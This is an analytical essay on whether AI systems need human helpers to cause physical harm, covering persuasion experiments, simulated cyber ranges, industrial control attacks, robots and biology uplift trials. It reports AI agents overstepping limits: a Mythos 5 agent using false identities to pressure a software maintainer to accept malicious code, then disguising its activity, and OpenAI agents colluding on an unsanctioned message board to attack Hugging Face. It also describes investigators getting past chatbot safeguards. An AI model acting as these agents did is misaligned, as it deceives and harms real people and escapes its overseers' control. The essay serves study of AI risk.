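These effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, they offered those from the fourth experiment another £1, and the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave. The AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would not hinder an AI that needed a quick favour, but one that needed a helper to stay committed for months would have to keep talking to them. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated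 conversations would sustain the effect.

### From a donation to a crime

The donation result can't simply be extended to helping to hurt someone. Giving away part of a £1 windfall is cheap, legal and admirable, so the donors didn't have to act against their conscience or risk arrest. They were also paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, whereas a stranger who gets an alarming message can delete it. Even among harmless outcomes, success at one doesn't automatically carry over to another. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which the messages that changed people's attitudes were not the ones that got them to act.

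One reason to take the result seriously anyway is that a persuader can argue for something that sounds good while being wrong, or lying, about the harm it would cause. Participants in the study were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how far participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Someone who would never knowingly hurt anyone may still be deceived into causing harm.

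The second reason is that the study measures averages. These matter to a charity that wants to raise its average donation, but a plot may need only one willing person, and an experiment on a few thousand ordinary volunteers provides very little evidence of how rare such people are.

Research on obedience suggests that people are less likely to follow orders from someone who isn't in the room. In the best-known version of Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s, about two thirds of participants followed an experimenter's orders to give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, the share fell to about a fifth, and some participants only pretended to obey. An AI that communicates by text is at least as remote as a voice on a telephone. A fifth is still a lot of people, but Milgram's participants trusted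 a university to prevent any real injury, and an AI might have no such institution behind it.

In several lawsuits in the United States, families allege that a chatbot encouraged a relative towards suicide. In another, the plaintiffs allege that a chatbot fed the delusions of a man who killed his mother and then himself. A complaint gives only one side's account of long conversations, often with people who were already unwell. If a court accepted these claims, they would establish that a chatbot's words can contribute to a death. They would not show that an AI can pick a stranger and persuade them to carry out a particular act, because the plaintiffs generally blame a product for being too agreeable and do not claim that it had a plan.

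### A maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent pressured a real person to do something harmful, without being told to. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the incident. AISI had set agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with access to the open internet and with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

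In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities and used them to pressure a maintainer, one of the volunteers or staff who decide which changes to accept. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

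An objector can fairly count this as support for premise 3, because the agent had to go through a person and that person refused. The conditions were also unusual. The public cannot use these models in that configuration, a mistake in the instructions led the agent in some runs to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, and AISI could not tell to what extent the agent thought the people were part of a fictional test.

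But the refusal did not end the attempt. When someone challenged the agent in public, it tried to make its earlier activity look harmless and considered returning under another identity. AISI's security team stopped it by shutting down every run within an hour of an alert about unusual data leaving the test system. If nobody had been watching the traffic, the agent could have asked someone else.

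### One in three hundred

Suppose an AI asks 300 people, one after another, to do something harmful, and each has a 1% chance of complying. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one complies is about 95%, even though 99% of people would refuse. Halving each person's chance of complying to 0.5% only reduces the AI's chance of finding a helper to about 78%.

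Now suppose that each person also has a 5% chance of raising an alarm that ends the attempt. On average, six people in a hundred would then end it, one by complying and five by reporting. Compliance comes first about one time in six, and the attempt ends after about 17 requests on average. In general, if c is the chance that a person complies and r the chance that they report, compliance comes first with probability c/(c + r), as long as the list of people is long enough for one or the other to happen. The table gives the results for 300 people and a compliance rate of 1%.

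| Chance that each person raises an alarm | Chance that someone complies first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 88% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |

An AI that can keep asking people for help loses only one potential helper when someone refuses, but it can lose all the remaining ones if someone reports the request. If people are a safeguard against such an AI, it is mainly because some of them report its requests.

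The percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that everyone has the same chances and that one person's answer does not affect another's. An AI might choose people who are unusually likely to agree and unlikely to talk, which would improve its chances. Or it might repeat a mistake that puts everyone off, in which case 300 requests would be little more effective than one. The calculation also assumes that people who agree will do the job properly, but the party in San Francisco suggests that many would not.

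The most important assumption is that the requests come one at a time. Software can send 300 messages at once. About 15 people would then report the request, but if the willing person acted before anyone responded to the reports, the chance of success would return to 95%. A report also has to reach someone who takes it seriously and can stop the AI. Reporting a suspicious message to a website that only closes one account is hardly better than deleting it.

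Plans that need several knowing helpers are much more likely to fail. If the AI needs three people out of the 300, it finds them about 58% of the time when nobody reports anything. With a 5% reporting rate, the chance that three comply before anyone reports the AI is one in 216. In the discussion at Understanding AI, the essay's author used similar reasoning in reply to a reader who had made the remote-worker comparison. The author considered an AI trying to build an army with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million virtual workers. It would need a large skilled workforce and permits for its factories, local officials would want to meet the chief executive, and recruits would work out what they were building. Some would tell the government, which would probably shut the project down while it was still small. The remote-worker comparison works for a delivery, but it doesn't explain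 how thousands of employees would fail to notice that they were making weapons.

The reply is weaker against a plan that needs only a few people, or one that divides the work into errands that look innocent. Someone who collects a parcel for $25 has nothing to report, so the reporting rate for such errands could be close to zero. Far more than 1% of people would also agree to do them, as the TaskRabbit worker did. How much harm an AI could do this way depends on whether such errands can add up to something dangerous without any one person, shop or marketplace seeing enough of them to become suspicious.

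## Machines, infrastructure and robots that software can operate

Software can directly control a pump or a robot arm on a network, whereas an errand needs a person to run it. According to Premise 3, such machines are safe because people control them. But if an AI system can operate one, it doesn't have to ask a person who could refuse, so people have to keep the AI away from the controls or notice what it is doing in time to stop it.

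### From a command to a moving part

Software already runs much of the machinery in power stations, waterworks and factories. Sensors measure things such as temperature and pressure, and a small industrial computer, called a controller, compares the readings with a target. The controller then sends an electrical signal that opens a valve a little or slows a motor. It may do this many times a second. Control room operators set the targets and watch the readings, but they don't approve each adjustment. If an intruder gets into the control network and changes a target, the controller may carry out the change just as it would for an operator.

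The SANS Institute, a training body, prepared a working power generation system for security teams to defend in NATO's annual Locked Shields exercise. The system had close to 70 physical control devices, which 16 teams were to defend. According to Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise*, the teams would see turbines slow down and circuit breakers open or close as a result of what happened on the network.

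An intruder who reaches the controls may not be able to cause a disaster, because many plants have protections that don't depend on software. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the controller is doing, and some motors will start only if someone turns a switch beside them.

The best-known example of software damaging equipment is Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010. It interfered with centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at a plant in Natanz, Iran, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Stuxnet caused the damage through the plant's own machinery, which shows that software can have serious physical effects without a body.

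Stuxnet shows that software can damage machinery, but it is much weaker evidence that software could have done so without people. Its makers, widely believed to be the American and Israeli governments, knew the plant it attacked in detail. The plant's control system had no connection to the internet, so someone probably carried the program in on a portable drive, perhaps without knowing it.

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an even older sabotage program, fast16, whose core parts date from 2005. It falsified the results of engineering simulations without any sign of a fault. It never touched machinery, so any physical damage would have come through engineers who trusted the false results.

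Successful attacks on machinery are rare. A good explanation, from the same article, is that sending a command to an industrial controller is easy, but few intruders know enough engineering to choose one that will break something. The security company Kaspersky listed roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, and only a handful reached the machinery. In one of them, an intruder destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system at an Israeli food producer, whose engineers spent most of a week rebuilding it. A program aimed at water plants failed because of an error in its code, and its makers had never finished the part meant to do the damage.

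Attackers' lack of engineering knowledge is an awkward protection to rely on against AI, because it no longer helps once a model can supply that knowledge. A relief valve, by contrast, works no matter how much the attacker knows.

### Tests on simulated networks

AISI measures how far AI models can get in a cyberattack by running them on "ranges", simulated networks with weaknesses for the models to find. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes one range that imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete, and another that imitates an industrial control system and takes seven.

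AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the corporate range, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. It did not complete the industrial range, but it got stuck on the ordinary computing parts, so its failure was poor evidence about how well it could handle industrial equipment.

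AISI then tested a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. It completed the corporate range in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May.

With a 30% success rate, ten independent attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts help here just as they do in the search for a willing person. In a real plant, though, an early failure might alert the staff and make later attempts harder.

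Attempts are also cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a full-length run at about $85 for two slightly older Anthropic models, Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It estimated $46 for GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, which got as far on the corporate range as Opus 4.5. When people can download a capable model, its developer can no longer monitor how they use it or take it back, which removes one of the human checks in premise 3. More computation per attempt also improves results. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress*, performance rose by roughly the same amount each time the researchers multiplied the available computation by the same factor, and they saw no plateau.

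These two ranges were easier to attack than many real networks because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A simulated plant also can't show whether a real plant's mechanical protections would have prevented the damage.

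AISI's next range, Zero Energy, had stronger defences. It imitated the network of a company doing sensitive research, with automated protection on its computers and no planted route for an attack. AISI gave the models only an objective. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and models solved it the first time AISI used it.

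Even this network lacked some of the most important defences, including a security team. AISI had turned off some of Windows' protections for technical reasons, along with the models' own safeguards against misuse. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The models only had to gain control of some Windows computers, and no machinery was involved.

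AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the two models can do. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating them as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. The models might do better on the same network with more money or a human guide, but still do worse on a network with people watching it.

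Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that sells security services, tested AI models on real industrial equipment. Its laboratory in Virginia imitated a manufacturing plant, with hundreds of devices, working controllers and a robot arm. Models met all eight objectives the firm had set, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In one run, a model went from breaching the outer network to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another test, a model found the robot arm, took control of it and moved it.

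Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that Booz Allen chose the environment and the goals and did not name the models, and that the results need independent replication. The models also had to wait for a person's approval before doing anything physical. People could therefore have refused every movement, but this supports premise 3 only where such approval is required. It was a rule of the test, and a plant's equipment won't require it unless someone has built it to.

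The plant's defences had some effect. Security tools flagged unusual activity, although an alert is less help if the attack takes 16 minutes and the responder needs half an hour. In one run, a local setting on the equipment blocked a remote attempt to start a motor. The models often found another route, but a setting that someone can change only at the machine is harder to get around.

### Intrusions outside the laboratory

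AI agents have also entered real computer systems without authorisation. The largest known case is the attack on Hugging Face, the AI platform, between 11 and 13 July 2026. The research organisation METR, formerly ARC Evals, investigated the attack and published its findings in August. It reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be working in isolation during a cyber test, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test was scored. OpenAI says Astra, which was still unreleased in July, was not involved.

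The attack caused no known physical harm, but its timing matters as much as its outcome for premise 3. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. People had set up the test and turned off safeguards, as the L.A. Times column rightly said, but those who could have stopped the agents did not recognise what the agents were doing until a week after the attack had ended.

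Anthropic has reviewed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. After its own incident with the software maintainer, AISI scanned around 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Breaking into a software company doesn't show that an agent can damage a power station. Hugging Face's computers store models and data, so an agent that controlled all of them would still have no industrial machinery to operate. A water utility has such machinery, but its control systems may be on a separate network from its office computers. For example, intruders who used commercial AI models against a Mexican water utility got into its office systems but failed to reach the controls, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used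 AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*.

In the six months before October 2026, other attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI. Together, the cases show that intruders can do physical damage and that AI agents can break into computer systems, but no agent in these cases broke in on its own and then damaged equipment.

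### A robot dog and a beach ball

Pumps and turbines each do one job in one place. A robot that can move around and handle different objects is closer to the hands that the objection says AI lacks. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) apply the title's term to systems that perceive the physical world, act in it and learn from doing so, though they admit that it is partly a marketing label for newer robots. Some of these robots run on models that take in images and words and produce movements much as a chatbot produces text.

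A language model can also control an ordinary robot by writing a program for it. Automated laboratories already work similarly, with software sending instructions to machines that measure and mix samples. People still have to stock these laboratories and repair the machines, but they don't have to carry out each experiment by hand.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much a language model could help people with little experience of robots. In August 2025 the company randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers into two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. Each team got a commercially available robot dog and had a day to make it fetch a beach ball. They had to do this first with the manufacturer's handheld controller, then with a steering program they wrote themselves, and finally by programming the robot to find and bring back the ball on its own.

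The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage came at the start, in connecting a computer to the robot and getting data from the robot's sensors. The team without Claude discarded the easiest method because of misleading information online, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. That team was faster at some of the later tasks, such as writing the program to steer the robot, but its program was harder to use.

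The most dangerous moment came from an arithmetic mistake, without any intent to harm by the people or the model. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, but the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser was standing close enough to grab the robot and switch it off before it hit anyone.

Two teams on a single day are a very small sample, and the participants used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed the second team more than it would have slowed other people. The trial tested how well Claude helped people do the tasks, but when Anthropic checked whether the same model, Opus 4.1, could do them alone, the model got stuck connecting to the robot.

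Less than a year later, a newer model no longer did. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated part of the trial with Claude Opus 4.7 working by itself. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and its move to each new task. The table compares the average of three attempts with the human teams' results.

| | Team without Claude, 2025 | Team with Claude, 2025 | Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 |
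|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the four tasks that all completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |
| Programmed the robot to fetch the ball by itself | No | No | No |

Opus 4.7's speed came mostly from choosing a workable way to connect to the sensors and writing code that often worked the first time. A person also needs these software skills before using an unfamiliar machine. But to fetch the ball, the robot had to see where it had rolled after each push and correct its next movement. Opus 4.7 could get the robot behind the ball but could not control the push well enough. Ilie and colleagues say the result does not mean language models have solved robotics, and they note that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics.

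The model controlling a robot can refuse a harmful command even when no person is there to do so, but this safeguard can fail. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes experiments by Barez and his colleagues in which AI-controlled robots easily rejected openly malicious commands, but text prompts still got them to do hazardous things without any tampering with the hardware. A robot's refusals are therefore only as reliable as those of the language model inside it. Because the prompts came from people, the experiments are evidence about misuse, not about robots that turn on their owners.

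### Bodies or brains

People who doubt that robots will soon make AI much more dangerous often point to the limits of hardware. Software can be copied in minutes, but someone has to build each robot, charge it and replace its worn parts. Perlo and colleagues, who worry about embodied AI, concede that companies have been slow to pair the new models with hardware good enough to act on their abilities. They also describe a "reality gap", in which a model trained to move in simulation behaves differently in the real world.

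A humanoid robot's half-marathon in Beijing in 2026 can support either side of the argument. The robot finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. In 2025 the robots had taken more than two and a half hours. Barez attributes much of the improvement to a change in how robots work, not just to better motors. But the winner ran a pre-mapped route in its own lane, and a support crew followed in case something broke. Software would have difficulty using a robot against the people who keep it running.

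Reliability matters more for a robot than for a program attacking a network, because a robot that falls down the stairs may need someone to pick it up, while a program that fails on a simulated network can start again. A robot that performs each step of a job correctly 99% of the time will complete a 100-step job without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

Project Fetch suggests that software was the limit in at least one case. With practice, people could use the handheld controller to make the same robot nudge the ball back to its starting point, so its body was good enough. An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience later programmed it to do so by itself. Opus 4.7 couldn't control the robot well enough, but control can improve without a new robot. If software is also what limits many other machines, an update could make robots that people already own much more capable. But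 pushing a light ball around a warehouse demands little of the hardware, so it is weak evidence about whether today's robots could repair a generator, even with excellent software.

Factories around the world use several million industrial robots, but most would give an AI little ability to act physically. They repeat a programmed movement in a fixed place, often inside a cage, and an intruder who took control of one could do little beyond the reach of its arm. Robots that could enter an unfamiliar building and do varied work there are far rarer. For now, an AI could exert more physical power by controlling the pumps, turbines and breakers that people have already installed and that paid staff maintain.

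Barez argues that a robot's safety should not depend on the AI being right. He proposes zones around people that the robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake for when the AI fails. The same principle makes a relief valve useful in a power station. For machines, this principle is also the best defence of premise 3, provided the software can't switch the protection off.

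## People who use AI to do physical harm

Premise 3 assumes that people will refuse, but in misuse the person making the request wants the harm. The AI supplies what that person lacks, such as knowledge, a plan or labour.

That leaves the model and the company that runs it to refuse dangerous requests. Developers train models to reject them, and companies can watch for suspicious conversations and close accounts. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested these safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the tests triggered safeguards on all four, but that investigators got past them and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. GAO judged the resulting attack plans largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog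 Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended.

The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to make the plans, so it is hard to tell how much the chatbots contributed. Anthropic questioned whether the tests showed any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but had not done one. Its tests are good evidence that safeguards can fail, but much weaker evidence that chatbots make attackers more capable.

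### What counts as uplift

Uplift is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a task with AI help than with other available tools, such as internet search. It is measured as either the ratio of the two probabilities or the difference between them. Someone who has never baked bread might produce a decent loaf 50% of the time with a good cookbook. If a chatbot raises that to 60%, the ratio is 1.2 and the difference is ten percentage points.

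A chatbot's correct, detailed answer provides no uplift if the person would have found the same answer in a cookbook. A chatbot can also provide negative uplift by confidently giving the wrong oven temperature. Researchers can't watch the same beginner learn the same thing both with and without a chatbot, so they compare groups, ideally formed at random.

The ratio and the difference can give opposite impressions, especially when novices and experts are both involved. The numbers in this table are invented.

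| | Number who try | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Ratio | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | From 1 to 10 |
| Expert groups | 10 | 20% | 30% | 1.5 | From 2 to 3 |

The novices' chances rise tenfold, but 99% of them still fail. The expert groups gain far more in percentage points, but the novices account for nine of the ten extra successes because there are so many of them. The table could therefore support concern about either lone attackers or governments. Which threat is greater depends on how much damage each success does, and an organised group with money can probably do much more.

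Both measures also hold fixed the number of people who try. If AI made an attack look easier, more people might attempt it, and harm could rise even if nobody's chance of success changed.

### Good answers and working hands

Novices with AI do very well on biology tasks that can be done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of problems relevant to biological security. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Some participants could use several leading AI models and the internet, while others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had attempted four of the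 problem sets without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

The comparison with experts somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while Zhang and colleagues gave the novices ample time. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, and another 47 did the programming ones. Even so, a fourfold gain over a group that could search the internet is large. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting as much from the models as they could have.

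But in a test, the candidate is given the problem. In a laboratory, a beginner has to notice that there is a problem, often from something that an expert would see was wrong at a glance. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice and find hard to put into words, like how bread dough feels when it needs more kneading. A mistake that would lose one mark in a test may ruin several weeks' work in the laboratory, and a novice will have trouble spotting it.

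*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes "real uplift" from uplift in knowledge. In its pilot study, people with no laboratory experience were given a complex but common research procedure. Some could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, while others had only the internet. The study was too small to produce a statistically significant result.

### A trial with 153 novices

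*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger trial. The research organisation Active Site ran it with money from Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

The researchers recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet only and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters off. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus. They had goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged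 the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The number who completed them differs by only one person, so the result does not suggest that AI made people worse at the tasks.

The trial also does not rule out that AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it, but both turned out far lower. They calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

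After the trial, the researchers decided to fit one statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If the statistical model is sound, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

Suppose that 20 out of 100 novices would complete a task with the internet alone. The central estimate means that about 28 would complete it with AI, but the interval runs from 15 to 52. That range includes a moderate handicap, no effect, and a gain that most security officials would take very seriously. Hong and colleagues put the probability of at least some benefit at about 85%. The interval makes a tenfold gain on a single task very unlikely for these people and these AI models.

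An attacker would have to complete several tasks, and the gains from using AI might multiply across them. Three independent steps with a ratio of 1.42 each would give an overall ratio of about 2.9, or 18 if each step's ratio were at the top of the interval. The trial's results don't support such large compound gains. Its estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, though this estimate rests partly on the same few completions.

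Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In one core task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, against 55.3% without, and they did so about six days sooner. In another, the models often gave wrong answers. The AI group submitted its first requests for supplies earlier in that task, but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos can show people what to do with their hands.

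This result gives the objection some support. More than nine in ten novices failed, even with a laboratory, free materials and AI models that wouldn't refuse. Outside a trial, an attacker would also have to set up the laboratory, obtain the materials and avoid attention. But this protection exists because the work is difficult and beginners lack practical skill. It would be much weaker against someone who had already trained in a laboratory, and even among the novices, five people managed the core tasks without any AI.

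The trial also tested only particular models. GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the end, and every model released since then is outside the study. The interval of 0.74 to 2.62 describes uncertainty about the effect of mid-2025 AI when used by people with four hours' training in using it, not the range of effects future models could have. If a 2026 model made novices five times as likely to succeed, that would not contradict the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

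### What the developers decided

AI companies have judged some newer models to be more dangerous than the trial alone would suggest. In July 2025 OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could use a browser and other tools, as "High" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI uses that rating for models that could meaningfully help novices to cause severe harm. The company said that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and was applying the rating as a precaution. The rating triggered stricter safeguards, but it does not measure how much the model would help a novice.

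Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare expertise needed to develop new ones, so that a well-funded team would no longer have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

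In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would treat Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, though it wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold. It concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach the higher threshold, CB-2, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially increase their chances of success.

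Part of the evidence was a trial in which seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. Outside experts graded their work. Anthropic reported significant uplift over the internet-only group, but the trial was small and assessed only plans. The company described the plans as plausible on paper but still limited by practical problems that the model couldn't solve. Reviewers also found arithmetic errors, overoptimistic plans and invented figures that the model presented as confidently as real ones. A chemist might catch these flaws, but the novices in Hong's trial often could not.

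Later models received the same two verdicts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, explains that the model is broadly more capable than earlier ones that the company had "conservatively treated" as CB-1. The label therefore carries over from earlier models and isn't new evidence each time. In September Anthropic also applied CB-1 but not CB-2 to Mythos 5.1. Two of its chemistry experts found the model about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third scored it zero.

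Outside specialists took part, but Anthropic ran most of these tests itself and made every final decision. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a LessWrong post, examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and agreed that the model was unlikely to have reached CB-2. But it pointed out that the tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three on chemical weapons, and criticised Anthropic for not asking any third party to check the conclusion before release. A company has a commercial reason to find its products safe enough to sell, and sceptics suspect that AI companies also like to make their products sound powerful. Independent testing would help with either problem.

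The companies' judgements and Hong's trial are compatible. The models are about a year apart, the people differ in skill, and most of Anthropic's evidence concerns plans and answers, while Hong's participants had to produce something that worked. Anthropic also tested versions of its models without the usual safeguards. The public versions have filters that block many requests about biology and chemistry, so ordinary users would get less help unless they got around them. In Zhang's study, though, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards then in place.

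### What real attackers asked

Researchers can't randomly assign attackers to use a chatbot, so the evidence on real attacks comes from police, prosecutors and court documents. This evidence can usually show what a suspect typed, but rarely what the suspect would have done without the chatbot.

On New Year's Day 2025, a US Army soldier killed himself in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, and the vehicle exploded, leaving seven people with minor injuries. MS NOW's *New Year’s incidents highlight the rise of AI-enabled terror* reports that police said he had used ChatGPT to research the attack, and that Sheriff Kevin McMahill called it the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a particular device. OpenAI responded that its systems provide publicly available information and warn against harmful or illegal acts, according to The Media Line's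 *Las Vegas Cybertruck Explosion Linked to Suspect’s Use of ChatGPT*. The chatbot may have saved him time, but the police account does not establish that he needed it, and as a serving soldier he may already have known some of the answers.

In April 2025, a student shot and killed two people at Florida State University. A year later, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *ChatGPT Allegedly Advised Florida Gunman Where and When to Shoot Last Year* (2026), he said that ChatGPT had advised the gunman on ammunition and on the time and place of the attack. OpenAI denies that the chatbot encouraged or promoted harm, and says that its answers contained information from public sources. If Uthmeier is right, the chatbot helped the gunman plan the attack. But as a student there, the gunman could have worked out much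 of this himself.

In other cases the chatbot contributed even less to the physical act. CBS News' *College students' killings latest case to rely on ChatGPT as evidence* describes a Florida man whom prosecutors have charged with killing two graduate students in April 2026. His reported questions to ChatGPT were largely about concealment. Court documents allege that he asked about disposing of a body and about gun and vehicle rules. When ChatGPT answered that one idea sounded dangerous, he allegedly asked how anyone would find out.

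In August 2026, Massachusetts prosecutors said that a teenager charged with murdering his mother and brother had asked ChatGPT for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about killing his family (CP24, *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT*, 2026). Such stories would not teach anyone a skill. They might conceivably help a person rehearse a crime or get used to the idea, which would affect whether he tried it, not how likely he was to succeed. They might also have had no effect. A chat log alone isn't enough to tell which is true.

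Chatbots have so many users that some would be murderers even if the software had no influence on violence. Detectives routinely search suspects' phones, so they find the conversations that came before a killing, but when a chatbot talks someone out of killing, there is no crime to investigate. These cases show that people who intend violence consult chatbots and sometimes get useful answers. They are poor evidence of how much violence the chatbots caused, and none of them is close to a catastrophe.

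### Whether the information was available anyway

When people blame a chatbot for an attack, a common reply is that the information was public. OpenAI said this in the Las Vegas and Florida State cases. As a claim about uplift, the reply means that p₁ is no higher than p₀, which public availability alone can't establish. A good library has most of the facts a surgeon needs, but few people could become surgeons by reading there.

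An AI system may help someone do harm by finding the right facts, connecting them and explaining them to that person. The *International AI Safety Report* makes this argument about weapons. Its 2026 edition, as quoted in a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, warns that AI can lower barriers by "combining and interpreting existing complex information on the Internet" and tailoring advice to a harmful purpose. The argument includes no estimate of how much AI lowers those barriers. Research is limited, according to the same summary, partly because studying AI help with weapons could itself be illegal or dangerous.

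Zhang's study is the most direct test of the reply that the information is available anyway, because both groups could search the internet. If access to public information were all that mattered, the groups should have scored about the same, but the group with AI was about four times as accurate. The reply is therefore wrong for difficult questions that can be answered on a screen.

The reply that the information was already public is stronger for Hong's laboratory, where novices got most of what they were able to use from the internet, particularly videos, and AI added at most a moderate amount. It is probably also right about much of what the attackers in Las Vegas and Florida asked, since many of their questions were simple and a search engine could have answered them. The reply is weaker when the information is harder to find, combine and apply.

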